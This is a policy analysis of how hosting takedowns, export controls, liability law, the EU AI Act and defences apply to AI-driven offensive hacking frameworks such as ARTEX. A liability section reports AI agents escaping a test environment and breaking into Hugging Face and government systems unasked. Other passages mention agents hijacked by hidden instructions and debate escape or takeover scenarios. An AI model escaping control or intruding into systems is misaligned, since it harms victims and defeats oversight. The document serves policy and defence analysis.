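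The publisher therefore has its best chance before release. It can test the model inside several offensive frameworks, because testing the model alone may underestimate what it can do. If the results are worrying, it can give defenders the model a few months early or offer the strongest version only through its own service. It could also leave material about attacks out of the training data, but defenders need much of the same knowledge. The publisher loses time or customers with each of these steps, and a competitor that skips them may gain both. A publisher acting alone may achieve little, so it would be better for several publishers to agree on these steps together.

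### Hosting firms and the campaign against illegal copies of Cobalt Strike

A framework also needs a computer to run on. *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026) notes that many of the exposed ARTEX consoles Censys found were on rented hosting. A hosting firm knows which account pays for a server, receives complaints about it and can switch it off. But it usually does not check what the server is running, and a customer who loses one server can rent another elsewhere.

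The best precedent for acting through hosting firms is the campaign against illegal copies of Cobalt Strike. Its owner, Fortra, screens buyers, so criminals mostly used older versions with the licence protection removed. In March 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group for sharing security information among healthcare organisations, obtained a US court order that helped them cut off servers running these copies. The order was based partly on copyright.

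Police joined in on a larger scale in June 2024, when Britain's National Crime Agency led Operation Morpheus. Investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries. Europol, the European Union's police agency, said 593 of them were offline by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% over two years. The average time from detecting a copy to removing it had dropped to less than one week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

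Few controls on hacking tools have such a clear measured result. But the count comes from Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, and it would also have fallen if criminals had hidden their copies better. The figure also measures the use of one tool, not the number of attacks. In August 2022 Microsoft had already reported attackers moving to Sliver, a free and open-source alternative, so some of the decline may be due to attackers switching tools. The campaign clearly made Cobalt Strike harder to misuse, but nobody has shown how many break-ins it prevented.

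Some of the conditions that made the campaign possible are missing for free frameworks.

| Condition | Cobalt Strike | A free framework such as ARTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators can recognise an illegal copy | Yes, because it lacks a valid licence | No, because copying is legal |
| An owner can sue over copying | Yes | Generally not, if users follow the licence |
| The supplier knows its customers | Yes, for licensed copies | No |
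| Scanners can find the servers | Often | Often, unless the operator hides them |
| Hosting firms will act | Most did in June 2024 | Probably, with evidence of an attack |

Fortra used its control over licences again in December 2026. After an intrusion that it called an "AI-driven cybersecurity event", it revoked every Cobalt Strike licence key and began issuing new ones (Cimpanu, 2026, *Cobalt Strike revokes all licenses after hack*). The revocation affects only new installations, and existing ones continue to work until they receive the new version. Free frameworks have no keys to revoke, but ThreatBook and ARTEX's developer have both chosen closed source for future versions. If criminals copy those versions illegally, the owners could use copyright against them, though the old free versions would remain legal.

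Hosting firms and police would have to act on what a server running a free framework does, because having the software is not in itself an offence. Researchers can sometimes observe this activity. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) describes how the security company's researchers watched attackers' agents at work from inside the operators' consoles. A hosting firm would have good reason to suspend a server if a report named the victim and time of an attack, but not if a scan merely found ARTEX on it.

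Removing ARTEX consoles in time is harder than it was with Cobalt Strike. The median ARTEX console stayed reachable for eight days, The Hacker News reports. If removal took one to two weeks, as it did in the Cobalt Strike campaign, about half the consoles could be gone before anyone acted. The 1,458 consoles that stayed reachable for 30 days or more, about 17% of the total, are more realistic targets. Blocking the addresses that attacks come from helps less, because researchers have seen ARTEX agents replace blocked addresses within minutes.

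Many of the long-lived consoles probably belong to lawful testers, who have little reason to keep moving them. A hosting firm that suspended every ARTEX server would interrupt their work and might leave a client with an unfinished test. Unless an attack is clearly under way, the firm could first ask the customer for the target's written permission and confirm it with the target. An honest tester should already have that document, since penetration testing without the owner's permission is illegal in most countries.

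## What export rules, licensing and liability can reach

Most of private companies' controls are voluntary, including Anthropic's decision to give Mythos only to chosen partners. A government can forbid an export, require a licence or punish someone. But each of these powers applies to a particular person or company, and a framework that thousands of people have copied may have nobody in charge of it.

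### Export controls on hacking tools

Export controls can cover software and information as well as physical goods (Cremean, 2026). The Wassenaar Arrangement, which China has never joined, is a group of states that coordinate their export rules for arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013, its 41 members added hacking tools to their shared list, under the name "intrusion software", because they wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. Each member then had to write its own rules.

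The Wassenaar Arrangement defines intrusion software as software that avoids a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and that also either takes or alters data or makes a program follow outside instructions. Members controlled the products that create, deliver or operate this software and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the software itself.

The US Commerce Department published a draft of the American version in May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. Security companies objected that defenders constantly exchange the same knowledge. A researcher might have needed a licence to email a foreign software maker a working demonstration of a flaw, and a company might have needed one to share such knowledge among its own security staff in different countries. Google warned that it might have to apply for tens of thousands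 of licences. The department dropped the draft, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted knowledge that people share to report flaws or respond to attacks.

A narrower American rule followed in October 2021 and took effect the next March. It lets companies send these products to most countries without a licence. They still need one for most sales to customers in countries such as China and Russia, and for any sale where they have reason to know the buyer will break into systems without permission.

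This rule makes sense for a company that sells hacking tools, because it can check its customers. But American export rules generally do not apply to published software, meaning software that anyone can get and pass on freely. A public GitHub repository clearly qualifies. The Wassenaar list has a similar exclusion. A company may therefore need a licence to sell a framework to a Chinese ministry, but not to publish the same framework for free.

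### Whether source code is speech

The exclusion also has a constitutional side. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export encryption software, even just to post its source code online. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled 2–1 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

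The full court withdrew the *Bernstein* ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, though people often cite the ruling as settled law. The government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the export rules.

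In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed, so a weaker justification was enough. The government would probably use the same reasoning to defend a law against publishing offensive frameworks, but it would still have to show that the law did not restrict much more speech than necessary. That would be hard because many lawful testers use the same code.

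Frameworks may have a better claim to First Amendment protection than models do, because much of an offensive framework consists of instructions and playbooks that a security student can read and learn from, while nobody reads a model's weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections anyway. In past censorship cases the Supreme Court has required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, and both would be worth having for frameworks too. An American who republishes code by a foreign author working abroad has constitutional protection, even though the author does not.

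### From the 2025 rule on weights to the Anthropic order

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exclusion because it left most open-source AI development uncontrolled. But the exclusion makes sense in terms of marginal risk, since there is little point in stopping a company from exporting something that foreigners can already download. A more serious weakness is that a company could have escaped the control by publishing its weights. The rule was never really tested, because in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it.

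A year later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). According to OODA Loop's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the order has three parts: stronger defences for government systems, a voluntary scheme under which companies work with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and more enforcement against criminal misuse of AI. The order expressly rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

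Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone until 1 July.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the directive's likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to cut off all foreigners worldwide from a product that previously needed no licence.

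It is also debatable whether using a model on Anthropic's servers is an export, because the weights never leave the company. Since 2009, Commerce had advised cloud companies that renting out computing power was a service, not an export. A company that disagrees with such a letter has few ways to challenge it, because the 2018 law exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual rules on court review.

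In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so the two articles represent one person's opinion. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. The best evidence is that, two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It launched the model broadly only after the administration reportedly gave a "green light" on 8 July.

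Another Just Security article argued that the June order alone could not lawfully have created a licensing system, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without plausible statutory backing. That may be right about the order, but an older statute gave Commerce another route. The largest American companies therefore now face what can fairly be called licensing, although it lacks the public criteria and right of appeal that an ordinary licensing system would have.

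### Why these powers miss a free framework written abroad

The American export rules give very different answers depending on how someone passes a program on.

| Case | Is an export licence necessary? |
|---|---|
| An American company sells a closed offensive framework to a Chinese ministry | Yes, if the product meets the technical definition |
| The same company sells it to a private security firm in Germany | Usually not |
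| An American publishes a framework's source code for free | No |
| A developer in China publishes a framework's source code for free | No |
| An American company lets foreigners use a closed model on its servers | Not normally, but Commerce demanded one for two Anthropic models |

ARTEX belongs in the fourth row for more than one reason. The rules mainly cover products that come from the United States, pass through it or contain enough American technology. A copy on GitHub's American servers might count, but it is published software, which the rules exclude. Even without that exclusion, a general-purpose framework such as OpenClaw would probably fall outside the rules, because it was not specially designed to create or control intrusion software.

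Congress could remove the exclusion, but GitHub would then have to check who was downloading, and copies already on foreign sites would stay there. A third Just Security article makes a similar objection to export controls on open models: developers would need to identify their users, which would destroy the open access that makes the models useful and do little about misuse inside the United States.

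The Anthropic order worked immediately because Anthropic could turn its models off. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, a licence requirement in June would have changed very little. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if applied at the right points in the supply chain. For a free framework, the obvious point is before publication, but the government usually doesn't know then that it exists.

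Blacklists have a similar gap. Zhipu, a Chinese company that publishes powerful open-weight models, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The listing restricts exports to Zhipu but does not stop an American from downloading its models. Sanctions could reach further by forbidding all dealings with a company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called them "on the table", according to a commentary in Lawfare. The commentary also mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

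Some critics of banning open models still want legal duties. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees with the industry that a ban is a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks as other AI companies would. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning export controls that don't work and focusing on the firms that provide access to models. The second approach fits the ARTEX evidence better, at least where attackers rent their models. Any federal rule would also have to survive in court. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave little room for regulating open weights.

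China's government has the most direct power over developers in China. Its 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities already prohibit distributing programs made specially to exploit flaws for harmful purposes. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), Beijing is also moving towards tighter control of models. Developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Such a review might keep some dangerous models away from foreign criminals, but it would do little to reassure other countries about Chinese intelligence services, which could still use the models that Beijing held back.

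### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation looked at where the models come from and whether American companies have a cheap domestic alternative, among other questions (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The investigators examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

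The House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026) finds that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. The chairs compare them to Huawei's network equipment, which small American phone companies bought despite an official warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model could be harder to remove, because someone can modify it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

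The comparison with Huawei works for dependence on a supplier but less well for spying. A company that runs a downloaded model on an isolated server sends nothing back to China, whereas Huawei's customers needed continuing maintenance and updates. A model can still contain hidden faults, which ordinary tests may miss, according to the report.

The chairs are also concerned about attackers. An American AI company reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attack programs about as well as Claude Mythos Preview from five months earlier. Someone could remove Zhipu's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A five-month lag is not much protection when the older model was already so capable. This is a stronger point than the report's conclusion that China's models are no longer safely six months behind in cyber security, because five months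 is hardly different from six and falls within the UK institute's estimate of four to seven.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, testing the models systematically, and requiring a list of the AI components in a product. Such a list could also help with frameworks, because a utility may not know that a supplier's software contains one.

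These measures would mostly protect American buyers. The South Korean intruder ran ARTEX with a DeepSeek model, and an American purchasing ban would not have affected that attack. The proposed American open-weight programme could help attackers if it produced a model as capable and cheap as DeepSeek's. The chairs want the programme for good economic reasons, but the government would have to test such a model inside offensive frameworks before releasing it.

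### Open-source software and agents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers companies outside the EU if they offer AI systems there or if people there use the output. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans or need to meet its transparency rules. It also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

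A framework such as ARTEX may not need the exemption. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the European Commission's view that an agent is an AI system and contains at least a general-purpose model. ARTEX comes without a model, so its published code is arguably only a component of an AI system until an operator connects a model. The operator could then have duties under the Act, though a criminal operator is unlikely to fulfil them.

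The EU's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in courts or university admissions. Its list of high-risk uses does not include hacking tools. General-purpose agents are harder to classify because one agent can do many jobs. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the documentation suggested such uses. The EU has since delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

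The Act therefore deals with misuse mainly through the companies behind the most powerful models. Publishing the weights does not exempt them if their model poses a "systemic risk", roughly meaning that it matches the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that follow it must assess the risk of cyberattacks and test their models with tools and supporting software, which is a good way to find out what a framework adds to a model's abilities.

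Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the usual safeguards will work as well on agents. A filter that catches a single illegal request may miss a long series of small tasks like those in the September 2025 campaign. Enforcement is also weaker once a company has published a model's weights, since a fine would not disable the downloaded copies.

### Prosecuting the attacker

Countries don't need a new crime to prosecute people who use agents to break into computers. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) already prohibits intentional access without permission, and someone who gives ARTEX a target and an objective clearly intends the access, even if the agent chooses the individual steps.

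Catching the attacker is much harder. Nobody has confirmed who attacked the South Korean firms, and if the intruder is a Chinese citizen, China will not extradite them. The enforcement part of the June order can give American investigators more time for such cases, but it cannot bring a suspect to court. If police catch someone, the agent's session histories may help prove intent.

### Charging or suing the framework's author

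A developer's liability depends mostly on intent. In 2018 an American court sentenced Taylor Huddleston to 33 months in prison for creating NanoCore, a program for controlling other people's computers. He had sold it on a forum popular with hackers and admitted knowing that some buyers planned to use it for crime. The developer of ARTEX gave it away, described it as a tool for authorised testing and withdrew it after the attacks became public. A prosecutor would need private messages or similar evidence to show that the stated purpose was a pretence.

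A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who distribute programs designed mainly for computer crime, but only if they intend others to commit such crimes with them. Germany's constitutional court held in 2009 that a similar German offence did not cover dual-use tools. Without that exclusion, the developer of almost any penetration-testing program could face charges.

A civil suit would not require the victim to prove a crime, but American law offers little help here either. The CFAA lets victims sue attackers but expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. A hospital would have to rely on state negligence law, and the framework's author could argue that the criminal caused the damage. The usual open-source licence disclaims all liability, but it would not bind the hospital, which never accepted it.

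The R Street Institute's *Open-Source AI in America* instead recommends shielding open-source AI projects from liability according to their risk. This would reassure volunteers working on low-risk tools, with little downside for anyone. Offensive frameworks are harder to write rules for. A reasonable condition might be that their authors respond to evidence of misuse, but the threat of losing the shield would matter only to those with something to lose, such as ThreatBook, a company with assets and customers. The person behind the name Autumn-27 could ignore an American judgment.

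### Whether model companies are criminally liable

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had also accessed Australian government systems. Nobody at OpenAI or among its customers had asked for these attacks. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) collected opinions on whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies.

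Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for accountability at a Senate hearing. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read "like a criminal indictment". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, argued that the first company whose agents broke out might have been surprised, but that after several such incidents a company can hardly claim it didn't know this could happen.

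Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a CFAA charge under the current law. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Bailey also doubted that changing the law would necessarily help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

Bailey has the better reading of the current statute. Ohm's substitution is a strong argument that someone should answer for the damage, but prosecutors would have to prove intent, and the substitution replaces a program with a person who can form it. Kajunju's argument comes closer, though knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that a particular agent is entering a particular company's server. That general knowledge is much better evidence of recklessness or negligence, which a civil court or regulator could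 act on. Johnson reports that some experts would use the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, while others prefer civil suits, state regulators or new laws.

The debate is about a company's own agents, so it does not settle whether the company is liable when a customer uses its model to attack someone. In that case the customer has the criminal intent, and the company looks more like a supplier. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it had used their ordinary services. A victim would have a stronger case if the company had ignored a specific warning about the customer.

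Liability of this kind could also change which models attackers use. A closed-model company or a firm renting out access to DeepSeek could be negligent in handling requests that the publisher of a downloaded model never sees. If courts hold liable only those who could have noticed an attack, companies may monitor less, or publish their models' weights and give up control. A duty to test models before release would reduce that incentive because it would apply to companies that publish weights as well as those that keep them closed.

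### Making careless operators pay

A careless operator is usually much easier to find than an attacker. Suppose a penetration tester has permission to attack one company's network, but the agent also enters a supplier's. The tester probably lacks criminal intent, but chose the tool, its permissions and the level of supervision. The supplier would have a plausible negligence claim, particularly if the tester had ignored earlier signs that the agent went outside its permitted targets.

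The same goes for an employer whose OpenClaw agent leaks customers' data after reading a hidden instruction. In Europe, data protection law already requires organisations to secure personal data, and regulators can fine those that don't. A sensible court would ask whether the agent needed the access it had, and whether the employer followed published advice on isolating it.

Many of the ARTEX installations that Censys found had no password. If a stranger used one to attack a clinic, the clinic could argue that the owner had left a dangerous tool open to anyone. The owner would reply that the stranger's crime caused the harm. There is little precedent, but someone who runs an attack tool should probably have a duty to restrict access to it.

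The AI Act is also weakest on operators. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that organisations using high-risk systems have only light duties to keep logs and monitor performance, although they may have the most control over what an agent can reach. Liability could fill some of this gap without restricting the published code, though it would do nothing about an anonymous operator on a rented server. Insurers would have a reason to check how clients set up their agents, and clients such as hospitals or testing companies would have a reason to follow their advice.

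## Defending the targets

Export rules, bans and lawsuits only work if a government can find someone to apply them to. A water utility's defences work against anyone who attacks it, whether the attacker's framework came from GitHub, a private fork or an intelligence service. They also work against intruders who don't use agents, so money spent on them isn't wasted if agents turn out to be less dangerous than the agencies expect.

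### Why known weaknesses still matter

Constantin reports that, according to Florian Schütz, director of Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. The flaw is often an old one. The Swiss NCSC says agents exploit default or easily guessed passwords and known vulnerabilities in systems connected to the internet. Britain's NCSC reached a similar conclusion on the same day, finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

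Old flaws remain useful to attackers because many owners never fix them. In the second half of 2025, organisations reported 57 ransomware incidents to the Swiss NCSC. Akira, the leading type of ransomware, did much of its damage through SonicWall network devices whose owners had not followed the manufacturer's instructions for fixing a flaw from 2024. These organisations had a serious problem before ARTEX existed.

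The FBI's November notice describes ARTEX's traffic as "forensically noisy". It may set off alerts, but the attack moves so quickly that defenders have little time to coordinate a response. The alerts are therefore of little use unless the defender's software can act on them automatically. In some attacks, security software on individual computers blocked the agents' attempts to reach the servers that manage a network's accounts. But the agents also looked for machines without that software, so a single unprotected computer can undo much of the protection.

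### Which stage each measure affects

The Swiss NCSC published six recommendations with its first confirmed cases. The FBI added its own in its December notice and in Countershift, a 90-day campaign that began on 30 November. Most of the advice is familiar, and different parts of it affect different stages of an attack.

| Measure | Who recommends it | Stage it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer systems reachable from the internet | Swiss NCSC, FBI, CISA | Finding a target and getting in |
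| Critical patches within 24 hours | Swiss NCSC | Getting in |
| A second proof of identity at login, or a passkey | Swiss NCSC, CISA | Getting in with a stolen or guessed password |
| Narrow permissions for every account | Swiss NCSC, CISA | Spreading |
| Short-lived credentials for programs | FBI | Spreading |
| Automatic containment | FBI | Spreading and stealing data |
| Human approval before an organisation's AI tools make payments | FBI | Causing damage |

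Reducing exposure is hard mainly because organisations don't know everything they have online. The FBI says ARTEX excels at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals, old applications and sites that a single department set up. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a guide for organisations that run essential services, recommends that they scan their own networks from outside and compare the results with their official inventories. CISA does this scanning free for American government agencies and critical infrastructure.

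The 24-hour deadline covers only critical updates for systems reachable from the internet. According to the FBI's December notice, agents quickly combine several minor misconfigurations to gain control of a system. The deadline may not cover any of these, because each may be too minor to count as critical. The FBI therefore recommends first fixing whatever lies on a path to important systems, instead of working down a list ranked by severity. An organisation could reasonably use the deadline for critical flaws and the FBI's method for everything else.

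Programs have credentials too, and these often never expire. The intruders in the ConnectWise attack relied on a program's stolen credentials. (The FBI's guide now describes the 2,250 sign-ins as attempts, unlike its November notice.) A credential that expires after an hour gives a thief much less time to use it, though an intruder who controls the system that issues credentials can get another.

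Automatic containment means software cancels stolen credentials or isolates a machine immediately, and staff review the decision afterwards. But stopping new sign-ins doesn't always end existing sessions, so an intruder could keep working in an account that its owner believes is closed. The FBI suggests testing this with a practice account.

The rule about payments applies to an organisation's own AI tools, which an outsider can hijack with hidden instructions. It also covers changes to records and system settings. It would not stop an intruder who logs in as an accountant and makes a payment directly. To prevent that, an organisation needs a second person to approve large payments, as many banks required long before AI agents.

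### A three-hour intrusion and a 24-hour deadline

Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, notes that the FBI repeats in its campaign the figure of under three hours from first targeting to privileged access, again without saying how common such speed is. The FBI's guide also cites a security company's finding that attackers begin scanning for a new flaw 15 minutes after its announcement. In the fastest quarter of the intrusions the company investigated in 2025, the thieves had data within 72 minutes. Those intrusions happened before ARTEX, so such speed is not new.

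Suppose a water utility has a website where customers pay their bills. At 18:00 on a Friday, the maker of the website's software announces a critical flaw and releases a patch. An attacker's agent starts attacking the utility at 20:00 and would have an administrator's powers three hours later, at 23:00. Its noisy traffic sets off an alert at 20:15. The on-call responder sees the alert at 21:00 and confirms the attack at 21:30, but needs a manager's permission to take the website offline and can't reach one until 23:30. All of these times are invented except the three hours the agent needs.

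| Response | Takes effect | Compared with 23:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Software restricts the website automatically | 20:15 | 2 hours 45 minutes early |
| Responder acts on standing authority | 21:30 | 1 hour 30 minutes early |
| Responder waits for permission | 23:30 | 30 minutes late |
| Utility installs the patch at the deadline | 18:00 on Saturday | 19 hours late |

The utility could follow the Swiss advice exactly and still lose control of the server. Installing the patch on Saturday would not remove an intruder, so the utility would also have to check for one. The cheapest improvement is to give the responder permission in advance, which would save two hours and require no new software. Mboizi (2026), in *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*, reports that the FBI wants organisations to decide who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services.

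If the attacker only wanted customer data and took it 72 minutes after starting, the theft would be over at 21:12, before the responder had confirmed anything. Only the automatic restriction would come early enough. Measures already in place on Friday would also help. An intruder who controlled the website's server would gain much less if it had no route to the pumps and could read only a few customer records at a time.

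The deadline is still worth meeting because most attacks don't come on the first evening. If attacks on a flaw were spread evenly over 30 days, a patch after one day would come before about 97% of them, compared with 53% for a patch after two weeks. Real attacks probably come earlier, and agents will make them come earlier still, so quick patching becomes more valuable but also harder.

### Giving defenders the same frameworks

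Traditional penetration tests happen occasionally, and the FBI points out that they only measure resistance to attackers working at human speed. The FBI recommends automated testing, which is what offensive frameworks were supposedly built for. Unlike an attacker, a network's owner can give the agent a map of the network and test accounts, and doesn't need it to avoid detection.

In the ARTEMIS study, the cheaper version of the agent cost $18 an hour in model fees. At that rate, a ten-hour run every month would cost $2,160 a year, enough to pay for 36 hours of a professional's time at the study's rate of $60 an hour. But someone has to supervise the agent and check its many false findings, and human testers still catch flaws that it misses. A utility would probably do best with frequent automated tests and an occasional human one. The Swiss postal case is a small example of paid, authorised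 testers using an agent to find a way in first.

The evidence on repair is better. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech by Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's NCSC. Horne said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The figure doesn't show how many of these flaws AI found or how many were exploitable, but repairs on that scale still benefit defenders.

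A hospital benefits only when it installs the updates. Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record. A thousand fixes a month from one project is more than 30 a day. Few would fall under the Swiss deadline at any one organisation, but someone still has to work out which ones do.

Agents may eventually help with that as well. Futurescot describes the British agency's vision of "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that contain intruders at machine speed. Microsoft already sells something similar. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) describes a product that turns a single article about a threat into checks, detection rules and a ranked list of repairs. This is the vendor's own description, so independent tests should measure how many intrusions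 the product stops and how often it interrupts legitimate work.

Defenders don't need ARTEX for any of this, since they can buy a commercial product or hire a testing company. The case for free frameworks is strongest for organisations that can afford neither. But these organisations are also the least able to check the results, fix what the agent finds or notice if an attacker hijacks it.

### Small utilities, old equipment and automatic shutdowns

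A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, even before accounting for holidays and illness. A small water utility may have one IT employee or none. It can hire an outside provider, but should ask what the provider will block without first asking permission, since some services only send alerts.

John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, calls the FBI's recommendations "solid" but says towns need money to carry them out. *Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative* (The IT Nerd, 2026) also quotes his view that very little usually comes of such campaigns. Strand sells security services, so he would benefit from the funding, but it is hard to see how a town without IT staff could meet a 24-hour deadline without it. Britain's NCSC makes a similar complaint about richer organisations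 in its *Cyber chief* announcement, which blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving longstanding weaknesses exposed.

Government responders can't provide the missing defense during an attack. The FBI's cyber strategy says the bureau can send specialists within hours of a significant incident, which is quick by normal standards but may be too late for a three-hour intrusion. The bureau's plan to share warnings within minutes instead of hours could help more, but only if someone at the utility is awake to read them or software can act on them.

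Industrial equipment is harder to protect than office computers. A pump controller may be decades old, its manufacturer may no longer issue patches, and installing a patch may mean stopping the pump. CISA recommends that owners remove systems they can't patch or protect them in other ways. A utility can't easily remove its pumps, so the realistic choice is to separate them from the internet and the office network. The FBI acknowledges that standard incident response doesn't always suit such equipment and is assigning a specialist in industrial systems to every field office.

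Automatic containment can be dangerous in industrial systems. Isolating a control room, unlike isolating one employee's infected laptop, could leave operators unable to see the pressure in a pipe. Shutting down can also cause the harm the defender fears. In the Colonial Pipeline case, fuel stopped flowing because the company shut down its own pipeline. The FBI advises starting with narrow, reversible actions and leaving any decision that could interrupt an essential service to the person responsible for that service. For some industrial systems, it considers a restricted mode safer than a full stop.

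An attacker could also set off automatic protections deliberately. For example, the lockouts that stopped most of the sign-in attempts in the ConnectWise case can keep the real user out. If a few suspicious requests are enough to close a payment website, an attacker who only wants disruption doesn't need to break in. Limiting requests from the suspicious source would be a better automatic response than closing the website.

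### Whether ordinary security is enough

Many security professionals think established practice can handle most of the threat. CISA says frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques, and the British NCSC says AI has not made the basics obsolete. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), several experts make a broader version of the argument. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, lists familiar controls such as monitoring agents and limiting their permissions. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, rejects a warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, partly because it doesn't explain how the swarm would survive or escape the police.

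These experts were mostly discussing models that escape from their makers, not criminals with free frameworks, so their argument only partly applies here. A company can limit its own agents' permissions but not an attacker's. The claim that intruders use familiar techniques applies much better, because patching servers and protecting logins helps regardless of who is attacking.

The reply is that familiar techniques may soon stop being the main problem. The British NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December, says the progress of the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test supports this, since OpenAI's Astra models broke in without a deliberately planted flaw, and a utility can't patch a flaw that its supplier doesn't know about.

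Schütz's statement is still true in that case, but less reassuring. Every large program has flaws, as the thousand repairs to the Linux kernel show, and an agent needs to find only one it can exploit. The British agency's two positions are compatible, because its November advice was about attackers using cheap open models and its December warning was about the strongest models available. However, open models have recently caught up with the strongest ones within four to seven months.

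Ordinary security seems largely sufficient against the attacks seen so far, at organisations that practise it. Patching is less useful against unknown flaws, but narrow permissions, separate networks and automatic containment remain mostly effective because they are designed on the assumption that someone will get in. Even the Astra models succeeded only against a network that nobody was defending. A utility that relies mostly on patching should therefore start by separating its pumps from its office network, ideally before a free model can do what the Astra models did.

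## Choosing controls in proportion to the risk

Better defences help against any attacker, but a government still has to decide whether to restrict the frameworks. Some restrictions might prevent serious harm with few drawbacks, while others would mostly burden honest users. Judges face a similar problem when a government limits people's rights for security reasons, and their method works well as a checklist here.

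### The proportionality test

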